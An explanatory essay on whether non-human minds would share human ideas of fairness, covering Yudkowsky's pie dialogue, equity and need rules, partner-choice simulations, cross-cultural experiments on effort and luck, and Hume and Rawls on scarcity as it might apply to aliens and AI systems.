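# Would Aliens or Machines Share Human Ideas of Fairness?

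## What fairness means, and what the usual examples assume about bodies

Fairness is a standard people use to judge how goods, burdens and chances are divided among those with some claim to them. Philosophers discuss it as distributive justice, and psychologists and economists study it by giving people something to divide and watching what they do. Nearly all of this work concerns human beings, who get hungry, tire and fall ill, and who mostly need similar amounts of food. Philosophers can use imaginary aliens to ask how much of what people call fair depends on those facts. The question also applies to AI systems, which already answer questions about who should get what.

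In *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, three strangers named Xannon, Yancy and Zaire find a blueberry pie in a forest clearing. Yancy wants to divide it equally. Zaire wants half because he is hungry, with a quarter for each of the others. Xannon would be happy with thirds, but proposes to settle the quarrel by giving everyone's idea of fairness the same weight and averaging the three proposals. Two of the proposals give each person 12 thirty-sixths of the pie, while Zaire's gives him 18 and the others 9 each. The average gives Zaire 14 thirty-sixths and the others 11 each.

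Zaire and Yancy both object to Xannon's system. Zaire complains that there are only two theories and that Xannon is counting one of them twice. Yancy replies that dividing the pie into thirds already took Zaire's wishes into account, and asks what sort of agent would thrive under Xannon's system. One reader answered that Zaire could get five ninths by waiting until the others have asked for thirds and then claiming the whole pie. If the other two each claim the whole pie as well, the average goes back to thirds.

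The three never agree. Yancy thinks fairness is symmetry, whether or not anyone accepts it. Xannon thinks its whole point is to let people agree instead of fighting. Zaire thinks the word adds nothing to the fact that each of them wants pie. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy, arguing that "fair" has a definite meaning that Zaire's refusal cannot change. He had intended Zaire to be simply greedy, but some readers took Zaire's side, apparently because Zaire says "I'm hungry."

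### Three rules

Yancy's immediate sense that thirds are right is a *fairness intuition*, a quick judgment, made before consulting any theory, that a division or procedure is fair or unfair. Readers who were somewhat inclined to side with Zaire had one too. The pie is a *windfall*, a good that nobody worked for.

Researchers sort most such judgments under three rules. The *equality rule* gives each party the same amount, the *equity rule* gives each party a share in proportion to what it contributed, and the *need rule* gives more to whoever needs more. Gilgen and Zangger (2025), in *From principles to practice*, use the same three rules, though they call equity "merit", because together the rules cover most of what people appeal to with as little overlap as possible.

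Equity comes with a formula. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, credit it to Aristotle and write it as

$$\frac{O_A}{I_A}=\frac{O_B}{I_B}$$

where $O$ is what a person takes out and $I$ is what that person put in. Everyone gets the same return on each unit of input. If A and B put in the same amount, the formula gives them the same share, so equal division is a special case of equity.

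Aristotle was much less definite about what counts as the input, $I$. His chapter *Of what is just in distribution and its rule of geometrical proportion*, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, requires two things to be in the same ratio as the two persons who receive them. He writes that everyone agrees the ratio should follow some kind of merit or worth, but that they disagree about what worth is. Democracies go by free birth, oligarchies by wealth, other states by noble birth, and true aristocracies by virtue. His list does not include hours of work, and reading $I$ as effort is a modern habit. Even now, "input" can mean more than effort, since Debove and colleagues cite experiments in which people also reward talent and invested resources.

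Suppose A, B and C have baked a pie and cut it into 12 slices. A worked three hours, B two and C one. B's body needs twice as much food as A's, and C's needs three times as much.

| | Hours worked | Bodily need | Equality | Equity | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The equity column gives two slices per hour of work (12 slices over six hours), and the need column gives two per unit of need (12 slices over six units). B gets four slices under every rule, so B might be a good judge of which rule to use. The choice of rule changes A's and C's shares by as much as four slices each.

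Bodies clearly affect the need column in this example, but they may also affect the hours. C may have worked only one hour because of an illness that also makes C need more food. The equity rule would then give C fewer slices because of the same condition that earns C more under the need rule. Survey researchers have to watch for this overlap. When Gilgen and Zangger described some imaginary workers as being in poor health, they relied on earlier interviews that had checked whether people read this as need, and not as a hint that the worker would get less done.

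The equity formula's result also depends on when we start counting work. If all three walked an hour to the kitchen, and the walk counts as work, the hours become 4, 3 and 2, and the shares become 5⅓, 4 and 2⅔ slices. The formula can't divide a windfall, because nobody worked for it and the 12 slices would have to be divided by zero hours.

The need rule is also incomplete. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* (2024), a report on a laboratory experiment, defines need by a threshold, and people who have more than they require give some of it to those who have less than they require. Suppose A requires exactly one slice, B two and C three. Six slices then satisfy everybody, and the threshold doesn't determine how to divide the other six. Dividing them equally gives totals of 3-4-5, while dividing them by hours worked gives 4-4-4, the same split Yancy reaches by different reasoning.

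### How people combine the rules

People who divide something tend to use several rules at once. Gilgen and Zangger asked respondents in a representative Swiss survey to split 18,000 francs a month among an imaginary cleaner, nurse and doctor at a hospital. The workers' other characteristics varied at random. A worker described as very dedicated got about 830 francs more than one described as not very dedicated. Having two children added about 300 francs. Poor health, the most bodily need in the study, made no detectable difference.

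All of this is small compared with the doctor's premium over the cleaner, about 3,150 francs. Some of that premium presumably rewards years of training, and some may reflect deference to doctors, but the study's design cannot separate the two. People also expect pay to follow contribution, so a salary is not the most likely place for them to apply the need rule. The result fits the view that people weigh several fairness rules, and weigh them differently in different settings, better than the view that each person applies a single rule.

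Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020), in *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, studied need more directly by giving members of small laboratory groups different need thresholds and observing how the groups divided resources. Many participants responded to the needs of others, but less so as the thresholds rose, and their response dropped distinctly once a threshold passed the equal share. In the pie example, people would be less likely to meet C's claim to six slices, which is well above the equal share of four. The experimenters assigned these needs as numbers, and people may well behave differently toward someone who is visibly starving. Still, the finding suggests that people keep using the equal share as a reference point even when they respond to need.

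### Fair procedures

People sometimes judge how a group reached a division rather than the division itself. A *fair procedure* is a way of deciding that favours none of the parties, whatever the outcome. The plainest example is a lottery, which treats the parties equally but may leave them with very unequal amounts. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), which sets out principles of justice for data-based decisions, classes selection by unbiased lottery as a form of equality.

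Lotteries matter when dividing a good would make it useless. One reader asked Yudkowsky what would happen if all three travellers had been poisoned and the only antidote was a whole blueberry pie. If they split it equally, all three would die. Yudkowsky took up a similar case in a later essay, *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), where there is only enough pie to save one of three people from starving. He suggests that insisting on equal slices there would misapply one's own idea of equity, and that flipping a three-sided coin would serve it better.

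For a pie that can be cut, other readers offered procedures for dividing it. In one, somebody cuts from the centre to the edge and then sweeps a knife slowly round the pie. Anyone may call "cut" at any moment and take the piece the knife has passed over. Someone who plans to call at a third is safe, because either nobody calls sooner and they get that third, or somebody does and more than two thirds of the pie remains for the other two. The reader who described the method also saw that it would not help in the forest. Zaire does not accept that a third is enough for him, and no method of cutting can give him half and guarantee each of the others a third.

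### What the forest leaves out

The pie case looks simple because Yudkowsky removed most of what people quarrel about. *By Which It May Be Judged* specifies that the three spot the pie at exactly the same moment, that it lies in unclaimed territory, and that differences in work do not come into it. One reader of the original dialogue objected that an edible pie must have a baker close by, with a better claim than any of the three. That is a fair complaint about realism, and it also shows how much the example depends on its setting. With no baker, owner or first finder, equity gives no basis for dividing the pie, so the dispute is between equality and need.

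Yudkowsky's travellers still have human bodies. Each has one mouth and one stomach. All three get hungry and can digest blueberry pie, and nothing in the story suggests that they differ much in size. They are also easy to count, and "a third each" depends on that.

Readers of the dialogue and its sequels questioned these assumptions. One who had leaned towards Zaire wondered whether a person with a bigger body should always get more. Another proposed dividing by body weight, and then, on behalf of an imaginary rival, by metabolic rate, the speed at which a body uses energy. He reasoned that the number of persons is not the best guide to how much food is used. A third asked why the unit should be persons and not cells, and a fourth imagined Zaire dividing himself in half and collecting two shares.

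Suppose three creatures weighing 90, 60 and 30 kilograms share 12 slices. Dividing by headcount gives them 4, 4 and 4, and dividing by weight gives 6, 4 and 2. Now suppose the lightest uses energy three times as fast as the heaviest, and the middle one twice as fast. Dividing by metabolic rate then gives 2, 4 and 6, the reverse of the division by weight. Such differences in energy use would be bizarre among human adults, but not between a small mammal and a large reptile. "Equal shares" sounds like a complete instruction to people because they are similar enough that dividing by headcount, weight or appetite usually gives roughly the same result.

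The agreement disappears where human bodies differ sharply. One reader of Yudkowsky pointed out that it would be absurd to give every person on Earth the same portion of insulin, which diabetics need to live and most other people have no reason to inject. Another answered that diabetics pay for their insulin, and that anyone who needs more than others should earn it. So a few people arguing on a website did not share an intuition even about insulin, which is about as good a case for the need rule as there could be.

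The most telling reply came from a reader who distrusted the whole story. He noticed that it felt wrong for Zaire to get the entire pie, even if all three travellers agreed to it. He then pictured three ants finding a crumb of crust, taking care not to imagine them as little people. When one ant ate the whole crumb and the others did not interfere, the outcome seemed much less unfair to him. He was curious how the ants had settled the matter, but he no longer started out convinced that something had gone wrong.

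This is one man's introspection, and it has several possible explanations. He may care less about ants, or he may have assumed that ants do not mind or that ants from one nest have no separate interests to protect. But the arithmetic is the same as before, with three parties and a prize that looks indivisible but can easily be divided. His intuition changed anyway, and it seems to have depended on how much the parties resembled him.

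### Origin and transfer

According to an essay that PBS published, the values behind human fairness intuitions came from evolution, but how people interpret those values depends on how they get their energy. On this view, fairness means different things to foragers, farmers and people who burn fossil fuels.

The other question is whether a different kind of mind would have these intuitions, or come to have them. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason for doubt. It argues that expecting human reciprocity in an AI that never evolved among others of its kind is like knowing only biological arms and expecting a robot arm to need soft skin in order to bend. The analogy is a good warning against assuming that other minds must work like human ones, but it does not show whether fairness is like the skin, which a robot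 arm can do without, or like the joint, which any arm needs to bend.

Even if hunger and shared meals produced the human sense of fairness, beings without stomachs might arrive at similar rules because they too have to bargain. An AI system might instead acquire human judgments about fairness from text, without sharing any of the history that produced them. A *language model* is an AI system that learns from large amounts of human text to continue it, and that its developers then train further to answer and act. It has never been hungry, but the text it learns from is full of people arguing about who deserves a larger share.

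## Effort: do people reward work because their ancestors had to work for food?

Most people think that whoever does more of the work should get more of what the work produces. One explanation starts with food. Human ancestors had to hunt it or dig it up, and anyone who kept feeding idlers had less left for their own children. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Human ancestors had to spend effort to get food.
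2. Those who gave larger shares to people who had put in more effort left more descendants than those who didn't.
3. People today think that workers deserve more because they inherited this habit.
4. So a being whose ancestors never had to work for food would not think that workers deserve more.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. Rain makes streets wet, but a street can also be wet because somebody washed it. Likewise, something other than working for food might have given the alien the same intuition, so the argument also needs the premise that only working for food could produce it.

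The argument also has to be about ancestors, not individuals. Human parents feed their children for years before the children do anything useful, and the children still come to think that workers deserve more. For the same reason, we can't use the argument to predict what a language model will learn from human writing about effort and luck.

### How foragers share food

In the 1980s the anthropologists Hillard Kaplan and Kim Hill studied food sharing among the Ache of eastern Paraguay. They recorded who brought in each kind of food on foraging trips and who ate it. The whole band shared the meat, and a hunter's family got no special share of his kill. Families kept more of the plant foods they collected.

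Hunting is hard work, so this is a problem for the view that foragers simply reward effort. The usual explanation is that hunting also depends on luck. Suppose a hunter makes a kill on half of all days. A family that relied on him alone would go without fresh meat on the other half. If four such hunters pool their catches, and their luck is independent, all four fail on only one day in sixteen. Gathering is steadier, so gatherers gain less from pooling.

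Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, drew on this evidence in the early 1990s to argue that people have more than one sharing rule and apply them according to what they know about luck and effort. They proposed that people feel everyone should get some food when finding it depends on luck, but share with fewer people and expect something back when it depends on effort. The Ache pattern fits this claim but has other possible explanations. For example, a large animal is more than one family can eat before it spoils, so a hunter loses little by giving most of it away.

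If Cosmides and Tooby are right, working for food produced two intuitions, and only one of them rewards work. Yet effort may matter even when people share meat. Sharing protects a hunter who tried and failed, but it would soon break down if men could stay in camp every day and eat anyway. A band can therefore share meat regardless of how much each hunter caught and still care a lot about whether he went hunting.

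Debove and colleagues, whose equity formula appeared earlier, offer two ways to reconcile meat sharing with a preference for proportional rewards. People may stop caring about proportion once they are full, since another kilogram of meat is then worth little to them. Or good hunters may be rewarded later, in another form. They support this second explanation with findings that generous hunters and hard workers hold central positions in the social networks of small-scale societies. Delayed reward is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who sees equal sharing can always assume that the repayment comes later.

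### Why proportional sharing might pay

The need to work for food doesn't by itself explain why rewarding other people's effort would have benefited our ancestors. A selfish forager would apparently do best by taking as much as possible. Baumard, André and Sperber, in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, propose that the explanation is *partner choice*, the freedom to leave a stingy partner for a better one. Someone who offers too little ends up without partners, while offering too much leads to being exploited.

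They cite field reports that foragers do walk away from each other. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people constantly join and leave camps, and one party to a quarrel often moves off without admitting there was one. Inuit who disliked somebody in the band would put up their tent or igloo at the far end of the camp or go to another settlement. But a Chenchu man in India usually had only two or three other groups he could join, and if he was notorious enough, none of them would keep him for long.

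Debove and colleagues tested whether this pressure would produce proportional shares in a simulated population of 500 individuals. Each individual gets a random productivity of 1 or 2 at birth, which it keeps for life and does not pass on. It inherits, for each kind of partner, the fraction of the product it will offer and the smallest fraction it will accept. These fractions all start at zero, so the first generation offers nothing and accepts anything.

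In the simulation, two single individuals meet at random, and the computer picks one to decide how they will divide what they produce. The other knows the offer in advance and either accepts it or leaves. If it accepts, the pair produces the sum of their two productivities in every unit of time, and divides it as agreed, until a random event separates them. If it leaves, both get nothing while they look for new partners. At the end of a fixed lifespan, everyone reproduces and dies. Individuals that have gathered more have more offspring, and small random mutations alter the inherited numbers.

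Whether being choosy is worthwhile depends on the rate $\beta$ at which singles meet and the rate $\tau$ at which pairs split up. When $\beta/\tau$ is high, singles find new partners quickly and partnerships last, so they lose little by turning down a bad offer. The researchers kept $\tau$ at 0.01 and varied $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 1, so the ratio ranged from 0.01 to 100.

With cheap partner choice, the offers rose over the generations until they settled at these levels:

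| Sets the division | Accepts or leaves | Pair produces | Accepter can get elsewhere | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low producer | High producer | 3 | 2 | 66% |
| High producer | Low producer | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| High producer | High producer | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Low producer | Low producer | 2 | 1 | 50% |

These are the shares that the equity rule prescribes, and they come from what each individual could get elsewhere. Two high producers make 4 together and get 2 each on average, since neither has an advantage over the other. A high producer who accepts less than 2 from a low producer is therefore losing out. The mixed pair makes 3, so the low producer has to give up two thirds. It has no reason to give more, because it could get 1 by working with another low producer. In general, if the two productivities are $a$ and $b$, the second individual can insist on

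$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

of the product, which is exactly its share of the contribution.

This result depends on a pair's output being the sum of what each partner produces. Suppose two high producers worked so well together that they made 6, while a mixed pair still made 3. Each high producer could then get 3 by working with another high producer, so they would want everything a mixed pair made, and low producers would end up working only with each other. This case is not in the paper, but it suggests that partner choice gives people what they could get elsewhere, which matches their contribution only under some conditions.

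When individuals lost a lot by leaving, proportional shares never evolved. Whoever set the division kept most of the product, even if the other individual had produced two thirds of it. Two other versions of the simulation supported the main result. In one, productivity could take any value between 1 and 2, and small evolving neural networks set the offers and demands. In the other, individuals put in different amounts of time.

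The "resource" in these simulations is a number that turns into offspring, so it could stand for firewood or protection from lions as well as meat. High producers produce more because they were born productive, not because they try harder. Effort appears only in the version with unequal time. The model therefore explains why people would reward contribution, which is not quite the same as effort.

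The researchers name several limits. Everyone in the simulation knows everyone else's offers, with no gossip or lying. The simulated population has no camps or families, which could restrict real foragers' choice of partners. The model covers only the division of a product, not other matters of fairness. It also cannot distinguish biological from cultural evolution, because the same mathematics would apply if people copied successful neighbours instead of inheriting their habits. Debove and colleagues favour biology, partly because infants react to unequal treatment by about 12 months of age, but they agree that the data do not settle the question.

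Behaving fairly is also different from thinking that something is fair. Baumard and colleagues describe reef fish that let cleaner fish eat their parasites. If the cleaner cheats by eating mucus, the client swims off and finds another. This partner choice keeps the cleaners reasonably honest, but presumably neither fish thinks that the other deserves anything. Debove and colleagues answer that in humans, natural selection long ago produced an automatic preference for the outcome that bargaining would reach. This may well be true, but the simulation doesn't test it, because its individuals have only offers and demands, not opinions about what is fair.

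### Hanson's alternative

Robin Hanson, an American economist, explains fairness mainly through competition for mates rather than food sharing. In *Is Fairness About Clear Fitness Signals?* (2000), he notes that people often want games to reward the most able players rather than spread wins evenly. He suggests that people see life in the same way, as a contest to attract mates by showing good genes. On this view, social arrangements seem fair when success is a reliable sign of genetic quality.

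On this view, hard workers should earn more because their earnings help potential mates judge them. Success that comes from rich parents seems less fair because it is weak evidence about the child's own genes. Success from pure gambling seems even less fair. Hanson adds that hardly anyone wants to redistribute from the pretty to the ugly or from the witty to the dull, which is odd if fairness means equal outcomes. In his explanation of meat sharing, the band divided the meat, but everyone knew who had killed the animal, so the hunter still got the credit.

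The account covers a surprising range of cases, but there is little evidence for it. Hanson calls his list of common intuitions his "best guesses" and says that survey data would be nice to have. Many of his cases also fit an explanation based on partner choice, because wit and stamina are useful in a work partner as well as in a mate.

Neither theory depends on hunger, but they make different predictions about aliens. Under Hanson's theory, a species that reproduces by splitting in two and never chooses mates would have no reason to care whether success reflects ability, but under partner choice it would have the same reason as any other species, as long as its members work together and can leave their partners.

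### Effort and luck in experiments

In a *spectator experiment*, an uninvolved person decides how to split earnings between two workers. The spectator gains nothing either way, so greed should not affect the choice. For *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,334 online workers to do small tasks, along with about a thousand spectators from the United States and about a thousand from Norway. Each spectator decided for one real pair of workers. One worker started with six dollars and the other with nothing, and the spectator could move as much of the money as they liked.

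Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the six dollars. Others learned that the money had gone to the more productive worker. The rest also dealt with a lottery, but each dollar they gave to the loser took two dollars from the winner. To measure how much inequality a spectator left in place, the researchers used

$$\frac{|x-y|}{x+y}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the final payments. An equal split scores 0, a four-two split scores a third, and leaving everything with one worker scores 1. For two people this is the same as the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

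Spectators left much more inequality when it came from productivity. The Gini rose by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway, according to *Attitudes to inequality*, a review by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022). Making redistribution expensive had almost no effect. Averaged over all the conditions, Americans left a Gini of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24, a difference close to the real gap in income inequality between the two countries.

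The researchers used the choices to estimate how many people hold each of three views. Egalitarians split the money equally even when one worker has produced more. Libertarians let the winner keep everything even when the win came from luck. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck. By this estimate, 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians were meritocrats, the largest group in both countries. The countries differed mainly in the other two groups, with more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway.

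These categories are approximate. Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers had to estimate the number of meritocrats by comparing different people. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) gave 271 American MBA students several choices each, and 44.3% of them fitted none of the three types. Many of these students gave a lucky winner less than a productive one, but still more than the loser. The MBA students as a whole also accepted more inequality than people in four representative American samples taken together. Their divisions had a Gini coefficient of 0.43 when a coin flip decided the winner and 0.61 when performance did, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 in the representative samples.

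*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. It found that the source of an inequality mattered much more to people than the cost of removing it. The team's 2020 draft presentation of the results put the effect of productivity at 0.259 on the Gini scale and the effect of cost at 0.050. People across the world, then, tend to treat work as a reason for a larger share.

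The effect was smallest in India and China, followed by Bangladesh, but Chinese and Bangladeshi spectators made very different choices. Chinese spectators left more inequality than those of any other country when luck had decided the earnings, so productivity could not add much. Bangladeshi spectators left the least inequality of any country when productivity had decided the earnings.

Countries disagree mostly about luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press notice on the study's publication in September 2026, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. One of the researchers, Bertil Tungodden, warned in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere. In some cultures, people believe that everything that happens has a meaning, and a spectator who believes this might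 think a lottery winner was meant to win.

All humans descend from people who worked for their food, so this ancestry can't explain why Norwegians and Chinese disagree about lotteries. It could still explain why work counts for something in so many places. People usually state the effort intuition in a way that combines two claims, that workers deserve more and that people who did not work deserve less. The experiments support the first claim much more broadly than the second.

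### Effort or output?

In these experiments "merit" usually means output. The American and Norwegian spectators knew that one worker had been more productive, but not what the task was or whether that worker had tried harder. The Swiss hospital survey came closer to testing effort because it described some workers as very dedicated, and respondents gave those workers more.

Another way to separate the two is to let luck affect how hard people work. In an experiment by the economist Peter Andre, some workers received higher pay per piece by chance and did much more work as a result. Spectators rewarded the workers for their effort and made no allowance for the unequal incentives behind it, according to *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2024).

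A philosopher who thinks people deserve credit only for what they control might call this a mistake, because the workers with low pay rates might have worked just as hard if they had been offered more. A partner-choice theorist should roughly expect it, since a hard-working partner is useful whether the work comes from good character or a good contract. Hanson's theory seems to explain it less well, because random pay rates make output a poorer guide to a person's genes. But he also says that people tolerate outside influences on success if they can see and correct for them, so the result does not refute his theory.

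Preuss and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 1,170 American spectators and pairs of workers who competed for a single prize. In some pairs, a coin flip might decide the winner. In others, a random multiplier scaled each worker's output, so one worker could start with an advantage. Spectators moved 27.6% of the earnings to the loser in the coin-flip pairs and 23.3% in the multiplier pairs.

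Misjudged odds seem to explain much of why people appear to consider a head start fairer than a coin flip. When two workers are about equally good, even a small advantage often decides who wins, and spectators underestimated this. The gap shrank when the researchers told them how likely it was that the better performer had won. People may agree on what is fair and still choose different divisions because they misjudge how much of the result was due to work.

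### Children who reward work less

If foraging gave people the intuition that effort deserves reward, children who grow up among foragers should have it. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015) tested 155 children aged 4 to 11 from three societies: 56 from a German town, 54 from the Samburu herders of Kenya, and 45 from the Hai||om of Namibia, who live partly by gathering wild food. Among the Samburu, elders hold most of the wealth and make many of the decisions. The Hai||om have an egalitarian tradition that discourages accumulating wealth or showing off.

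The children worked in pairs, using magnetic rods to fish cubes out of two tanks. The experimenters had secretly made some cubes less magnetic, so that in one condition one child caught nine and the other three. In another condition each child caught six. In a third, the experimenter did the fishing and assigned nine cubes to one child and three to the other. In every condition the pair got 12 sweets or other treats, one for each cube, and the experimenter left the room while the children divided them.

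German children divided the treats almost exactly in proportion to the catch. Samburu children ignored who had caught more. Hai||om children shared more equally than either other group, and the catch had only a limited effect on their shares. The researchers concluded that some basic ideas of fair distribution are cultural norms rather than universal intuitions.

The Association for Psychological Science's *What's “Fair” Depends on Where You Come From* reports that when one child had caught more, German pairs' shares were as unequal as Samburu pairs' shares, but only the German shares depended on how much each child had caught. Measuring inequality alone would not have revealed this difference.

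The Hai||om fit the argument about food least well. Their families still gather some of their food, yet their children rewarded work less than children from a suburb with supermarkets did. Debove and colleagues cite the study both as evidence that merit counts among hunter-gatherers and as evidence that fairness varies between cultures. Both citations are defensible, because merit did count a little for the Hai||om children, but the study gives more support to people who stress culture.

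The game itself might also have favoured equal sharing. Both children were fishing, and the one with three cubes caught fewer because of weaker magnets, not less effort. The children didn't know about the magnets, but they may have noticed that some cubes kept falling off. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, a child who saw the catch as luck would want to share it, as the Ache share meat. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't vary how hard the children tried.

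Age and schooling also seem to matter. Schäfer and colleagues describe earlier work in which three-year-olds gave the larger part of a reward to the harder worker when they couldn't divide it equally. Yet Almås and colleagues report that most Norwegian fifth-graders were egalitarians, and that most students were meritocrats from seventh grade on. Young children may notice who worked harder but still split things equally when they can, which would help reconcile these results.

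Learning to count may be part of the reason children move from equal to merit-based sharing. Jara-Ettinger, Kidd and colleagues (2015), in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks*, linked this change to the age at which children learn to count. A child can share sweets equally by going "one for you, one for me", but needs some grasp of number to share them in proportion to work. A child might therefore think that workers deserve more and still be unable to divide twelve sweets into nine and three.

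Experience can also lead children to favour equality. In an American trial that Almås and colleagues describe, researchers randomly chose which three- and four-year-olds would attend a full-time preschool. More than two years after the programme ended, those who had attended were more egalitarian than the control group. Because the selection was random, the difference did not come from the children's ancestry or the way their families got food.

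### Ways of getting energy

The view that fairness depends on how people get their energy comes from *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), by the British historian and archaeologist Ian Morris. Morris thinks evolution gave everyone a few core values, including fairness, and that each way of getting energy favours a particular interpretation of them. Foragers move around in small groups and can't store much, so they tend to see equal treatment as fair. Farming societies need people to organise labour and defend land, so they tend to think it fair that lords and peasants get different things. Societies that run on coal and oil need mobile workers and customers, so they reject inherited rank, though they accept a good deal of inequality in wealth.

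Schäfer's three groups seem to roughly illustrate this. The part-time foragers shared most equally, the herders with powerful elders ignored merit, and the children of an industrial country divided rewards by results. But the comparison is weak evidence because the communities differ in many ways besides energy, and some Hai||om families also had pensions and occasional wages. The herders also don't quite fit Morris's scheme, which is mostly about farmers.

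The 60-country study raises a bigger problem because China, India, Norway and the United States all burn large amounts of fossil fuel, yet their people disagree sharply about luck. Wealth explains the differences somewhat better. Almås and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its income per person. They point out that the influence could run in either direction, since people may learn to approve of the institutions they live under or may build institutions that suit their views.

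If Morris is even partly right, food affects ideas of fairness through the kind of society people need in order to get it. We could then infer little about aliens' ideas of fairness from their diet until we knew how they had to organise themselves to get their food.

### Beings that live on sunlight

Imagine intelligent animals that feed through their skins and are full after a few hours in the sun. Suppose for now that everything else they value is just as easy to come by. The equity rule has no use here because all the inputs are zero, as they were for the pie in the forest. The partner-choice model doesn't apply either, since nobody produces anything or gains by having a partner. These animals might still quarrel over who lies in the best spot because good spots are scarce, but not over how much work each had done.

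Suppose these animals also face hailstorms that kill any without shelter. A strong builder can put up two square metres of roof a day and a weak one only one, but each needs a partner to hold the other end and can finish nothing alone. Two strong builders make four square metres and take two each, so a strong builder will want two of the three square metres it makes with a weak one. These numbers come from the simulation by Debove and colleagues, with roofs replacing its resource. As long as roofs affect how many young survive, the model predicts that proportional sharing will evolve, even though these animals have never had to work for food.

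Suppose next that the animals are rooted to the ground like trees and can build only with their immediate neighbours. They work just as hard and the hail is just as dangerous, but a builder who gets a bad offer cannot leave for a better one. The model predicts that whoever sets the division will keep most of the roof. So hard work produces the equity rule only if the worker can also take that work elsewhere.

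The work may not even have to be hard. Suppose the animals can walk again, and roofing grows out of their shells like fingernails, twice as fast on some as on others. The fast growers make no effort, but they have something their partners want and can offer it to somebody else. In the model they still end up with two thirds. The explanation no longer depends on food, and toil matters only as one way of making a contribution that requires giving something up. What the contributor gives up, for this purpose, is what it could have got from another partner.

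People do seem to care about effort itself, however, possibly because it helps them predict what someone will produce when results depend on luck. A shell-grower's shell already shows what it will produce tomorrow, so nobody needs to know how hard it tries. A hunter's catch is a much less reliable sign, because a good hunter can search all day and find nothing, while a lazy one may stumble over a sick pig. Someone choosing a partner for next week would therefore benefit from knowing who got up early, as well as who brought home meat. If that is why people admire effort, sunlight-fed builders would come to admire it too wherever the results of building depended heavily on luck.

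## Scarcity and need: would beings that never go hungry have any use for fairness?

The sunlight-fed builders needed a way to divide roofs because roofs were scarce. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines a world where nothing is scarce. The weather makes clothes unnecessary, the wild plants are delicious, and everyone has whatever they could want without working for it. He thinks people there would be kind and friendly but would never have thought of justice, because taking someone's apple does them no harm if they can reach out for another just as good.

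By "justice" Hume mostly means rules about property and promises, which is narrower than fairness. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rules of justice have merit only because they are useful to society.
2. They are useful because they settle who gets things that several people want and cannot all have.
3. Where everyone already has more than enough, there is nothing of that kind to settle.
4. So justice would have no place there.

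Hume's friend Adam Smith objected that nearly everyone hates injustice, while few people have ever thought about what society needs. Smith is right about how people feel, but a rule can exist for a reason its followers never consider. His objection still matters for aliens, because feelings about fairness could outlast their use. A species that became rich a century ago might still have many fairness intuitions from its poorer days, much as people with full fridges still crave sugar. Hume's argument is only about whether such intuitions would be useful.

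Hume then considers extreme scarcity. He thinks it is no crime after a shipwreck to grab whatever will keep you afloat, regardless of who owned it, and he doesn't expect people in a starving city under siege to die out of respect for somebody else's property. When even the greatest thrift can't save most of a society's members, he thinks the rules no longer do any good, and people may look after themselves.

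The American philosopher John Rawls built on this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the conditions under which rules of justice are useful the *circumstances of justice*. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes two kinds. The objective circumstance is moderate scarcity, where there isn't enough for everyone to have as much as they want, but the shortage isn't extreme. The subjective circumstance is that people have conflicting goals and values. Rawls also assumed that nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else.

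For a single good, we can write the three levels of supply as inequalities. Let $S$ be the supply, $w_i$ the amount that person $i$ wants, and $m_i$ the least that person $i$ can survive on:

$$\text{abundance: } S \ge \sum w_i \qquad \text{moderate scarcity: } \sum m_i \le S < \sum w_i \qquad \text{desperate want: } S < \sum m_i$$

If three travellers each want six slices of pie but need only two, 18 slices is abundance, 12 is moderate scarcity, and five is desperate want.

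### No hunger

A species that never eats has $w_i = m_i = 0$ for food, so it can't be short of food, but it can still be short of other goods. Hume's happy world needed perfect weather as well as free meals, and he noticed that people treat whichever good is scarce as property. In some countries, he writes, people own water but not land, because they have more land than they can use and water is hard to find. He also writes that nobody can wrong others by using air freely. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* uses the example of fresh air too, but limits it to the time before the industrial revolution.

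Machines don't get hungry, but they need electricity and chips, and both are limited. Suppose a data centre has 100 chips free tonight, and three companies each run an AI system there that could use 50. Together the systems could use 150, so chips are scarce. Time is scarce too, so waiting doesn't always help. A system whose answer is due at dawn gains nothing from a chip that comes free at noon.

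Having a stomach may even make abundance easier to reach, because a stomach fills up and so limits each $w_i$. A system that can always use another chip to check its work has no such limit, so no supply of chips would count as abundance, and rules for dividing them would always be useful.

However, scarcity alone doesn't give these machines a use for fairness. If one company owned all three systems and they all served the same goal, it would only have to work out which way of dividing the resources got the most done. Rawls's subjective circumstance, that the parties have conflicting interests, would not be met. It would be met if the systems worked for different owners or had conflicting goals of their own.

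### What hungry people do

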